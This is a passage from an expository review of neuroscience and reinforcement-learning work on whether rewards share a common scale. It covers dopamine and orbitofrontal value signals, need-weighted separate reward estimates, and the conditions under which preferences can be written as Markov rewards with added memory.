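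The evidence from rodents is less favourable. In rats, different groups of orbitofrontal neurons respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) damaged the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of rats' brains. The rats still chose the larger of two rewards, and dopamine neurons on the damaged side still responded to an unexpected extra drop, though less strongly than in healthy rats. The undamaged side may have guided the choices, but the dopamine result suggests that other regions can supply much of the information about value.

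### Food, money and faces in the scanner

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as brain regions become more or less active. These studies point to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the brain behind the middle of the forehead. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of this region tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money.

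Walasek and Brown doubt that there is a common currency, but they accept that activity in this area also tracks the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes. They describe a study in which activity towards the back of the area tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces. That result is more relevant than the others because a common currency is supposed to provide a rate of exchange. Pearce, Fuchs and Keller (2022), in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value for every type of reward when each type was analysed separately.

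Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that human imaging studies often find value signals closer to the midline than the neurons recorded in monkeys, in an area with different connections. They suggest several possible reasons, including weak or distorted fMRI signals from the central orbitofrontal cortex, but consider the discrepancy unexplained.

### Why overlapping activity does not prove a single scale

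*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* points out that when the same brain region responds to food and to money, this is consistent with the brain converting both into one quantity but does not prove it. Each point in a scan covers many thousands of neurons, so it would respond to both even if half of its neurons responded only to food and the other half only to money.

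A stricter test is to train a computer program to predict the value of one kind of reward from the pattern of activity across a brain region, then check whether it can predict the value of another kind. This worked for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in two studies, but both used only rewards, so the patterns might have reflected salience, which is how much something matters, whether good or bad. A £50 prize is both more valuable and more salient than a £5 prize. Punishments would separate value from salience, because losing £50 has a lower value than losing £5 but is more salient.

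Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, used the same technique across the senses. People chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained on the lotteries they saw could predict the value of those they heard, and vice versa. This suggests that the region's value signal does not depend on how people learn about an option. However, the study only tested lotteries, so it does not show that food and company share a scale.

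Rolls argues for a position in between, that the brain puts rewards on a common scale without converting them into a common currency. Imaging has shown that pleasant tastes and pleasant warmth on the hand activate the orbitofrontal cortex over a similar range. The common scale prevents any one kind of reward from always being chosen, and because the rewards remain distinct, the animal knows whether to look for food or warmth. Chosen value cells are some evidence against this view, because they respond to value regardless of flavour. But two juices satisfy the same thirst, so results from them can't show whether a neuron would treat warmth the same way.

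There are also more value signals in the brain than a single scale would seem to need. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, compare a monkey experiment and a rat experiment in which activity related to value appeared in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine, before it appeared in the frontal cortex. They consider three explanations for having several such signals:

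- The regions all do the same calculation. Stott and Redish think this is unlikely, because the signals differ in detail and appear even in the visual cortex.
- Value adjusts other processes. A neuron that detects a shape, for instance, might fire more when the shape is valuable.
- The brain has several systems for making decisions, and each works out value in its own way.

If the last explanation is right, two systems could rank the same options differently, and the brain would need a way to choose between the rankings. Nobody has yet shown whether the rankings always match. People's inconsistent choices might suggest that they do not, though those choices also have other explanations.

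### What one learned value cannot do

The first evidence about learning comes from an experiment on 12 rats in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The rats jumped on a salt lever as soon as their bodies lacked salt, though they did not have to press it because the salty water arrived in their mouths automatically.

A second lever, which came before sugar solution, attracted the rats no more than it had before they needed salt. They still ignored a third lever that had never predicted anything, so the drugs that created the need had not just made them more active. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the test day.

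A standard reinforcement learning agent could not have revalued the salt lever without tasting salt again. Suppose it has learned that the salt lever is worth −1, and salt is now worth +0.5. If each taste moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward the reward, the value rises to −0.85 after one taste and becomes positive only after the eleventh.

This does not rule out a single reward signal, because a scalar reward can depend on the state of the body. The agent fails because it has stored only the old total and has no record of what the lever predicts.

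### A value estimate for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a small change that solves the problem. Their learner works as follows.

1. At each step, it registers how much of each kind of reward it has received, such as r₁ for food and r₂ for water.
2. For each kind, it calculates a separate prediction error: δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(after) − Vᵢ(before). Here Vᵢ is its estimate of how much of that kind of reward is still to come.
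3. It moves each estimate a little way in the direction of its own error.
4. When it has to choose, it multiplies each estimate by the current need for that kind of reward, m, and adds up the results: V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose an animal has learned that an orchard offers 3 units of food and 1 of water, while a stream offers 1 of food and 4 of water. When the animal is hungry, food has a weight of 1 and water 0.2. When it is thirsty, the weights are reversed.

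| Place | Food estimate | Water estimate | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Stream | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The animal goes to the orchard when it is hungry and to the stream when it is thirsty, with no new learning in between. If it had learned only a single value for each place while hungry, 3.2 for the orchard and 1.8 for the stream, it would still go to the orchard on its first thirsty day.

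Separate errors also reveal changes that a single error would miss. If the orchard one day provides 2 units of food and 2 of water instead of the expected 3 and 1, the food error is −1 and the water error is +1. An animal that needed both equally and tracked only the total would have expected 4 and received 4, so it would learn nothing. It would then misjudge the orchard the next time its needs for food and water differed.

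To simulate the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues gave salt a weight of −1 during training and 0.5 when the body was short of it. The agent's estimate of how much salt would follow the lever stayed the same, but the lever's value immediately changed from negative to positive. The researchers chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, and they assumed that rats are born with a separate estimate for salt. The simulation shows the mechanism could work, but it does not test where the weight comes from. They suggest the brain could set the weight by how far salt is below the level the body needs, so the weight would be negative when the body has too much salt.

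An alternative is to keep one value estimate and include the body's condition in the state, like the charge of the robot's battery. Millidge and colleagues object that such an agent would have to learn about every combination of place and bodily condition. The rats had never been short of salt, so the agent would have had no experience of that condition to learn from. This objection is strong for a learner that stores each combination separately, but weaker for one that can generalise from other needs, such as hunger.

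Robinson and Berridge explain the change in behaviour differently. In their equation, the brain adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ (kappa) depends on the body's current state. With a learned reward of −1, a κ of 1 leaves it at −1, while a κ of 10 raises it to about 1.3. But the sugar lever did not become more attractive, so κ must apply only to salt. This explanation also requires the brain to track what kind of reward a cue predicts.

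Planning could also explain the result, if the rats foresaw the taste of salt and judged it by their present need. The successor representation is another possible explanation. In this method, an agent learns how often it will visit each situation after starting from any other. It can then revalue everything when rewards change, even in ways nobody foresaw, but it needs more memory than Reward Bases. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, it stored 1,296 numbers, while the Reward Bases agent stored 108 and did about equally well. The Reward Bases agent can store fewer numbers only if the kinds of reward that will matter are known in advance.

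Rats do not always revalue a reward at once. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which rats that had learned an action to obtain salt did not seek salt during a salt appetite until they had tasted it again. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes the apparent contradiction between this result and findings of immediate revaluation. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue, such as the lever, explains the difference. If so, separate estimates weighted by need may guide an animal's response to cues but not all its learned actions.

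Different kinds of reward may also need different discount factors. *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* reports that people discounted delayed food more steeply than delayed money, and that a person's discount rate for one did not significantly predict their rate for the other (r = −0.09). The Reward Bases model can easily give each kind of reward its own factor. But Millidge and colleagues' proof that their model gives the same values as an ordinary learner when needs stay constant requires all kinds to share one factor. If food and money have different factors, a standard return with a single discount factor could not describe how a person values both.

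### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

The Reward Bases model predicts that dopamine neurons differ in which kinds of reward they respond to. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed what they believed was the only published experiment to record single dopamine neurons while cues predicted distinct types of reward. A monkey saw one of five pictures, each standing for one of three amounts of juice or one of two amounts of banana. Based on its earlier choices, the monkey's two favourites were the largest amount of juice (value 1) and the larger amount of banana (value 0.7).

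Across the 19 neurons, the correlation between responses to the two favourite rewards was close to zero. If all dopamine neurons carried the same prediction error, those that responded most to one favourite should also have responded most to the other. Two neurons fired noticeably less when the picture signalled the larger portion of banana. A neuron that tracked only liquid content would do this, because the banana contained less liquid than the average reward in the experiment.

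In seven of the 19 neurons, the strength of the response to value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron at the threshold the researchers used. A neuron's preference in the first half of a session also tended to persist in the second half (r = 0.69). But value affected every neuron, and most responded to both rewards. This is evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron responds to only one kind of reward.

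The model also works without such strict separation. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network in which ten dopamine neurons each responded to a random mixture of the prediction errors for juice and banana, and the network still learned the right values for both.

Nineteen neurons from one animal are too few to establish how dopamine works in monkeys, as the researchers acknowledge. Each reward also had its own picture, so a neuron might have responded more strongly to one of the pictures rather than to the food. A statistical model that gave each picture its own response fit the data less well after the researchers accounted for its extra parameters, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Juice and banana also differ in taste and texture, so even a real difference in response to the rewards might not reflect a distinction between food and water.

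Fruit flies provide a clearer example of separate signals. Different dopamine neurons in their brains respond to sugar, water, courtship and punishment, and each group connects mainly to its own compartment. Researchers can use larger recordings to find out whether mammals have kept anything like this arrangement.

### Food and water cues in hungry mice

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded many more neurons while testing food and water in the same session. Mice learned that after one tone they could get a food pellet by poking their nose into one port, and after another tone they could get water at a second port. Hungry mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, and thirsty mice did nearly the reverse.

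Most dopamine neurons responded to both the food tone and the water tone (72% of 84 neurons when the mice were hungry, and 62% of 69 when they were thirsty). Unlike the monkey's neurons, the mouse neurons that responded more strongly to one tone also tended to respond more strongly to the other. But the size of the responses depended on what the mice needed. In hungry mice, the average response to the food tone was almost three times as large as the response to the water tone (1.48 against 0.51 on a standardised scale), and in thirsty mice the response to the water tone was larger by a similar margin.

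The researchers also created hunger artificially by using a drug to activate AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that normally become active when an animal needs food. In mice that had eaten and drunk as much as they wanted, this raised the average response to the food tone from 2.40 to 6.05, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. Ordinary hunger also increased the response to food cues but not to water cues, mainly because more neurons responded.

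These results fit a single signal better than separate ones, if hunger and thirst adjust the signal before it reaches the dopamine neurons. If every neuron carried the same sum, food error times hunger plus water error times thirst, each would respond to both tones, and hunger would raise only the response to food. Mamaligas and colleagues also reason that the adjustment probably happens elsewhere in the brain, because making a dopamine neuron more excitable would increase its response to both tones.

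But if every neuron carried only that sum, the regions that receive dopamine could not use it to keep separate estimates for food and water. The model works only if the neurons differ at least somewhat, and they may. Neurons' responses to one tone accounted for only 25–30% of the variation in their responses to the other, though noise in the recordings would also lower that figure. Some of the agreement may come from neurons that respond strongly to any sound. A tone that predicted nothing could have tested this.

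Mamaligas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which food and water in the gut affected largely separate groups of dopamine neurons, and these responses developed more slowly than responses to a tone. The difference resembles the one between the fast and slow processes in satiation. Dopamine neurons may therefore share a signal about what is coming but respond more separately to what the body has received. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which distinct but overlapping groups of dopamine neurons responded to food and to social rewards, so these rewards may be partly separate too.

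### Other reasons why dopamine neurons differ

Dopamine neurons could respond differently from one another even if there were only one kind of reward. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron receives information about only some features of a situation, such as a sound or the animal's position. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 4, made up of 3 because of a sound and 1 because of its position. The reward is 4, and each of two neurons receives half of it. The sound neuron's error is 2 − 3 = −1, and the position neuron's error is 2 − 1 = +1. The errors add up to zero, which is the correct total because the animal got the reward it expected.

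Millidge and colleagues point out that the neurons in this model still update a single value. Differences between neurons therefore do not by themselves show separate rewards. A change in the animal's needs is a better test, because a single stored value cannot change until the animal receives the reward again. Millidge and colleagues used their own model to explain an experiment of this kind, in which rats filled up on either food or sugar solution. The next time the levers appeared, the one that usually brought the reward the rats had filled up on triggered less dopamine release than the other, even before the rats had received that reward from it again.

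The EEG study of sweet and savoury snacks found no such change when people had eaten their fill of one snack. The EEG response is an indirect measure that may not depend on dopamine alone, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. But the rat result may not apply to people.

Dopamine neurons also respond to changes in a reward that don't affect its value. Takahashi and colleagues gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally, and sometimes switched the flavour without warning. Dopamine neurons in healthy rats fired more at the new flavour, then gradually less as the rats got used to it. A pure value error would have been zero. Under the Reward Bases model, a switch from chocolate to vanilla should cause a negative error for chocolate and an equal positive one for vanilla, making some neurons fire more and others less. The observed increase fits that prediction only loosely,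 although dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing has less room to fall than to rise. Still, their signal carries some information about which reward arrived as well as how good it was.

Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a *Nature* study from the same year in which researchers gave mice smells that predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays. Some dopamine neurons put more weight on immediate rewards and others on later ones. Separately, some behaved as if they expected large rewards and others as if they expected small ones. Together, the neurons represented a range of possible reward sizes and times, not just an average.

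This study concerns several predictions about one reward, not several kinds of reward. Suppose a smell means an even chance of 1 drop or 5. An optimistic neuron's prediction might be 4 drops and a pessimistic neuron's 2. If 3 arrive instead, their errors are −1 and +1. Both errors are in drops, and computing them requires no information about food or company. Such a range of predictions could still help an animal whose needs change. The researchers suggest that, by reweighting the same information, a hungry mouse could favour small, quick rewards and a sated one larger, later rewards.

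Dopamine also signals different things in different parts of the brain. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine release in four regions at once in seven mice. In two parts of the striatum, it mostly followed reward prediction error. In the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, it mostly followed how physically intense an event was. Even an unpleasant puff of air raised dopamine in all four regions.

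The researchers had no simple way to compare an air puff with a drop of water, so they had to assume the puff was more intense. The exact balance in each region is therefore uncertain. The response to air puffs is harder to dismiss, and it means that a rise in dopamine alone does not measure how rewarding something is.

### Separate mechanisms for liking and wanting

Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still reacted normally to sugar, which suggests that liking and wanting depend on partly different brain mechanisms. Robinson and Berridge describe a "hedonic hotspot", a small area in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) that can amplify the pleasure of a taste when researchers change its chemistry. Dopamine is more closely connected with wanting.

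Rats differ in how much they want a cue. When a lever appears shortly before food arrives somewhere else, some rats go to the food dish, while others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever. Pearce and colleagues report that both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers release more dopamine in the ventral striatum. Sign-trackers approach the lever even when doing so makes them lose the food. The expected pleasure of eating does not easily explain this, because it should draw them to the dish.

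The salt experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure, because the rats approached the lever although the very salty water had always disgusted them. It does not show wanting without any liking, because more than 80% of the rats also made the facial movements of liking when they saw the lever. Robinson and Berridge ran similar tests on other rats and examined their brains for a protein that marks recently active neurons. The protein increased most in the part of the nucleus accumbens that contains the hotspot, which again suggests that liking and wanting changed together.

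The distinction also limits what the juice experiments can show about satisfaction. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad measured value by what the monkeys chose, which need not match what they enjoyed. A neuron whose activity varies with the value of the chosen juice might reflect how much the monkey wants it, how much it enjoys it, or both. To find out, researchers would need a case in which wanting and enjoyment differ, such as a juice that a monkey keeps choosing after its facial reactions show that it no longer likes the taste.

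## When a preference can be written as a single reward

The researchers who recorded from monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons could assign a value to each juice from the animals' choices alone. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices allow this in general. Their theorem covers whole outcomes, such as an entire lunch. Reinforcement learning needs more, because an agent receives a number at every step, and even coherent preferences among lunches may not give the soup a fixed value of its own.

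### Four axioms for a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, or axioms, concern gambles over histories. A history is everything that happens from start to finish, such as soup followed by juice. A gamble assigns a probability to each of several histories, and a history that is sure to happen counts as a gamble with only one possible history.

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Offered soup or juice, she may answer that either would do, but not that she can't compare them.
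- **Transitivity.** If she likes soup at least as much as juice, and juice at least as much as bread, she likes soup at least as much as bread.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third one does not change her preference. If she prefers soup to juice, she also prefers a coin toss for soup or bread to a coin toss for juice or bread.
- **Continuity.** If she likes soup best, then juice, then bread, there is some gamble between soup and bread that she finds exactly as good as juice for certain.

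A person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns every history a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. Continuity provides a way to find these numbers. If bread gets 0 and soup gets 1, juice gets the chance of soup at which she is indifferent between juice and a gamble between soup and bread. If that chance is 70%, juice gets 0.7.

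Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change a person's preferences. A lunch that scores 20 is therefore not twice as satisfying as one that scores 10. Abel and Ho (2026) make the same point about rewards in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preference it helps to represent.

People may break any of the axioms. Someone who cannot compare a career in law with one in health economics breaks completeness, and someone who chooses among the three apartments by counting wins breaks transitivity. A parent breaks continuity if she would not accept even the smallest risk to her child for a better lunch. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that strict priorities of this kind lead to several reward numbers instead of one.

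Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives another reason to doubt that preferences over histories should satisfy independence, which is that people often judge what happened by what might have happened instead. For example, the more players in the gambling game had expected, the less a £2 win pleased them. The axiom can still hold if the odds count as part of the history, because £2 won against the odds and £2 won as expected are then different outcomes.

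Psychologists have found many situations where people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so a person can have coherent goals and still behave inconsistently. That is a fair defence if the aim is to design agents, but it helps less with describing people, because their choices are much of the evidence about their goals.

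### From whole histories to single events

With the four axioms, we can assign a number to each complete history but not a reward to each event in it. To assign those rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

The case without discounting is the easiest to follow. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person spends the afternoon on a walk or at a concert, and she will have a coffee first in only one of the two cases. The axiom requires her not to care which. Either way, she has an even chance of the walk, the concert and the coffee. In terms of utility,

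½u(coffee, walk) + ½u(concert) = ½u(coffee, concert) + ½u(walk)

and rearranging gives

u(coffee, concert) − u(coffee, walk) = u(concert) − u(walk)

So having a coffee first must not change how much better the concert is than the walk. With discounting, the coffee may shrink that gap, but it has to shrink the gap between any two histories by the same factor. If t is an event, and t·A means that event followed by A, the general requirement is

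u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from event to event. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, without mentioning utility, but it comes to the same thing once a utility function exists.

Their Markov Reward Theorem holds that a preference meets all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each event such that

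u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. The step from the axioms to the reward is short. Set the utility of an empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t with nothing after it. If B in the previous equation is the empty history, then u(t·B) is r(t) and u(B) is 0, which leaves the formula above. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

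Applying the formula repeatedly gives a return like the one that reinforcement learning agents maximise. Soup, juice and bread together are worth r(soup) + γ(soup)r(juice) + γ(soup)γ(juice)r(bread). If every γ is 1, this is the sum of the three rewards.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had already derived the same form from an axiom that is easier to check. They call a preference memoryless if adding the same event to the start of two histories never changes which one the person prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom, provided that γ may also be larger than 1. Writing the preference as a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

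Bowling and colleagues also had to define a preference between policies when the agent may act indefinitely. They count one policy as better than another if, from some time onwards, the person always prefers the histories it has produced so far to those of the other policy. Abel and Ho note that this choice is natural but not the only one, so a different reading of "goals and purposes" could lead to a different theorem.

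### Why soup and juice have no fixed reward

Suppose someone values a first portion of either soup or juice at 10, and a second portion of the same kind at 4.

| Lunch | Utility |
|---|---|
| One portion of either | 10 |
| Soup twice, or juice twice | 14 |
| Soup then juice, or juice then soup | 20 |

Suppose also that she judges gambles by their average utility. Her preferences then meet the first four axioms. Every lunch has a number, so she can compare any two, and her preferences can't form a cycle. For continuity, soup twice is exactly as good to her as a gamble with a 40% chance of soup and juice and a 60% chance of soup alone, since 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14. For independence, suppose soup and juice (20) and soup twice (14) are each mixed into a separate gamble with a 50% chance of soup alone (10). The gambles average 15 and 12, so mixing halves the gap from 6 to 3 but can't reverse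 it.

Now suppose that soup and juice each had a reward and a discount of their own. By the theorem's formula,

u(soup, juice) = r(soup) + γ(soup)u(juice)

u(soup, soup) = r(soup) + γ(soup)u(soup)

She prefers juice after soup, so u(soup, juice) must be larger. The two lines differ only in their last term, so u(juice) must be larger than u(soup). After juice she prefers soup, so by the same reasoning u(soup) must be larger than u(juice), which is a contradiction. Any positive discount γ leads to the same contradiction, even if soup and juice have different values of γ, and a γ of 0 would make her indifferent to what comes second.

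The fifth axiom fails. Soup and juice are equally good on their own, so the gap between them is 0, and it remains 0 under any discount. But after a portion of soup, the gap is 20 − 14 = 6.

Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure for working out rewards from preferences that meet all five axioms. For preferences that don't, the procedure can give wrong values, as it does for soup and juice. It finds an event's discount by comparing the event twice in a row with the event once: γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For soup this is 14/10 − 1 = 0.4. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.4, the formula gives the correct 14 for soup twice. It also gives 14 for soup then juice, which is 6 too low.

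A discount of 0.4 would describe someone whose first portion dulled her appetite for all food equally. General fullness can therefore satisfy the fifth axiom, but sensory-specific satiety can't, because it lowers the worth of one food more than another. General fullness fits only when food is the only thing on offer, because the discount applies to everything that follows. If she had soup at lunch, a concert worth 30 that evening would count for only 12.

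### Recording what she has eaten

The contradiction disappears if the state records what she has already had. A first soup or first juice then gives a reward of 10, and a second soup or second juice gives 4. With no discounting, soup twice adds up to 10 + 4 = 14, and soup then juice to 10 + 10 = 20. After soup, she chooses between a first juice and a second soup. After juice, she chooses between a first soup and a second juice. In both cases the first serving has the higher reward, so soup no longer has to be both better and worse than juice.

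Strictly, the theorem also requires her to rank impossible histories, such as a lunch that begins with a second soup. She can rank them by the same sums, and her ranking of them makes no difference because she will never face one.

The larger state also lets an agent do better. An agent that has no memory and sees only a table with soup and juice on it can't tell the first course from the second. If it always makes the same choice, it has the same thing twice and gets 14. If it tosses a coin at each course, it gets 14 half the time and 20 the other half, or 17 on average. Only an agent that knows what it had first can reliably get 20.

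These rewards follow the recipe of Bowling and colleagues, in which the reward for an event t after a history h is the change in utility that it causes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

A second soup, for example, gets 14 − 10 = 4. The recipe works for any utility function over histories, because the changes always add up to the utility of the whole history.

But the recipe is so general that it would work equally well for a person who liked juice only after an odd number of spoonfuls of soup. The existence of a suitable reward therefore shows almost nothing about a person except that she meets the first four axioms. Each event has a fixed worth again only because "soup" has become "soup, given everything she has eaten so far". A theory of satisfaction would have to add a claim about which parts of the past matter, and that claim could be wrong.

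### Tasks that no Markov reward can convey

A year before that theorem, Abel and colleagues studied a designer who can communicate a task to a learning agent only through a Markov reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of some fixed length. For each kind of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express.

One of Abel and colleagues' examples has the same structure as soup and juice. Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, and in each room he can press a red or a blue button. Alice wants him to use one colour in the first room and the other in the second, and doesn't care which is which. For red-then-blue to be better than blue-then-blue, red must have a higher reward than blue in the first room. But for blue-then-red to be better than red-then-red, blue must have a higher reward than red in that room. If she makes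 both of the policies she wants optimal, the two she doesn't want become optimal as well. Another of their examples uses a grid of squares, where the task is always to move in the same direction, whichever it is.

Bowling and colleagues show that the two-room task breaks the fifth axiom, because whether blue is the right choice in the second room depends on what Bob did in the first. They credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with resolving this problem through a simple method of constructing extra state. For instance, if the state includes the last button Bob pressed, Alice can give him a reward of 1 whenever he presses the other colour. On the grid, Bob would have to remember which way he first moved.

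Adding more state does not help with another kind of counterexample, in which the task concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose Bob always stays in the first room, and Alice wants him to be disposed to press red in the second. Whether he would press red or blue there, his history is the same, so his reward is too. The example conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a preference between policies depends only on the histories those policies produce. They make this assumption before introducing any axioms, and the example violates none of the axioms themselves. This limitation matters if one cares about a person's character, including what she would do in an emergency that never comes, but it matters much less for her satisfaction with what actually happens to her.

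To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, which allow 81 policies. Nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no Markov reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But Alice can convey some tasks in each of several environments separately, even though no single reward conveys them in all of those environments.

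These results concern Alice's whole ranking of policies, or her exact set of acceptable ones. If she only wants Bob to follow one particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. For example, she can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the problem "rather trivial". They study rankings because agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so a useful reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

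### How much of the past the state must hold

Recording the whole past is always enough, but usually more than necessary. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) works out the smallest memory that is enough. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same physical situation, if the person values each possible future the same after either one, and if this remains true whatever happens next. Someone who has had soup then juice can share a state with someone who has had juice then soup, if the order doesn't affect what either wants later.

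Economists often use a "habit stock" for this purpose, a running measure of recent consumption. For the soup eater, it might rise by 1 with each bowl and lose a fifth of its value every day. A bowl eaten ten days ago would add only about 0.11 to the stock, and one number could replace a record of every lunch. The stock would account for someone who has eaten soup daily for months, which a state that resets overnight would miss. But each food would need its own stock, and eating one food would have to affect the stocks of similar foods.

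Sometimes an agent needs to remember only a running total of its past reward. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of that total. One more unit of reward then raises satisfaction by 1 when the total is 0, but by only about 0.16 when the total is 9. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot represent curved functions of total reward like this one. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add the total to the state and call it the agent's stock. For many such objectives, the best policy then depends only on the current situation and the stock. The stock can also be a list of totals, one for each kind of reward, which can describe an agent that tries to keep several bodily needs near their targets.

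Memory is also necessary when a person discounts different things at different rates, as people seem to do with food and money. In Pitis's example about procrastination, a person either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Adding the two kinds of value gives the following totals.

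| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow she faces the same table and puts off work again. If this continues, she plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, she has to remember that she has already had her day of play.

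Pitis proves that the problem is general. When separate objectives have different discounts, no Markov reward can combine them into a preference that meets the four axioms, stays consistent over time, and ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. His solution needs only one more number in the state for each objective. In this example, the agent discounts everything by 0.9 a day, and the reward for play shrinks each day by a further factor of 0.5/0.9. Play then pays 0.50 today, 0.28 tomorrow and 0.15 the day after, while work pays 0.30 throughout. An agent that tracks the shrinking number plays once and then works. It is consistent because it makes every later choice using the weights it had on the first day. A person might reasonably object to being bound in that way.

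A small set of memory states is often enough when the reward depends on whether certain events have happened. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper, gives an algorithm that turns a history-dependent reward, written in a suitable logical language, into an equivalent problem with a Markov reward. More recent work uses reward machines, which move between memory states as particular events occur. A reward machine for lunch would have four memory states, one each for having had nothing, only soup, only juice, or both.

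### What the extra memory costs

The number of memory states can grow quickly. Recording whether someone has eaten each of ten foods takes 1,024 states. Recording the complete order of 20 choices between soup and juice takes more than a million. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that it is reasonable for an agent to learn from rewards that depend on the whole history.

The problem is harder when an observer is trying to infer a person's rewards from her behaviour. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the observer does not yet know the rewards, so he cannot summarise the past by adding them up. He would have to include the entire sequence of past situations and actions in the state.

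*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, the experience an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows at least in proportion to the number of states. Four memory states could then require four times as much experience as one, and 1,024 could require about a thousand times as much. In this worst case, learning about one state reveals nothing about the others. The lunch example is different because soup tastes the same whether or not one has had juice, so what the agent learns in one state can help in another.

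An agent can learn faster if it knows how the memory works. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) notes that no algorithm can reliably learn when rewards and events may depend on the past in arbitrary ways. For reward machines, it compares guaranteed upper limits on regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning. Actual regret may be lower. With O situations, A actions and Q memory states, the limit for a standard method grows with QO√A. The paper's own method, which learns about the environment and the memory separately, has a limit that grows with √(Q²E + O²A), where E is the largest number of relevant events in any memory state. With 100 situations, 5 actions, 4 memory states and 2 relevant events, the two expressions come to about 894 and 224. The standard figure would also be about 224 without any memory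 states, so in this example the memory adds almost nothing to the new method's limit.

Bourel and colleagues assume that the agent can see which memory state it is in. If it can't, it has to learn what to remember while it learns how to act. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen tested this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) with a puzzle in which an agent must find an invisible path across a grid. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path doesn't change, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can do better on the next try. Five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in only 14–20% of attempts, and one without memory succeeded in 6%.

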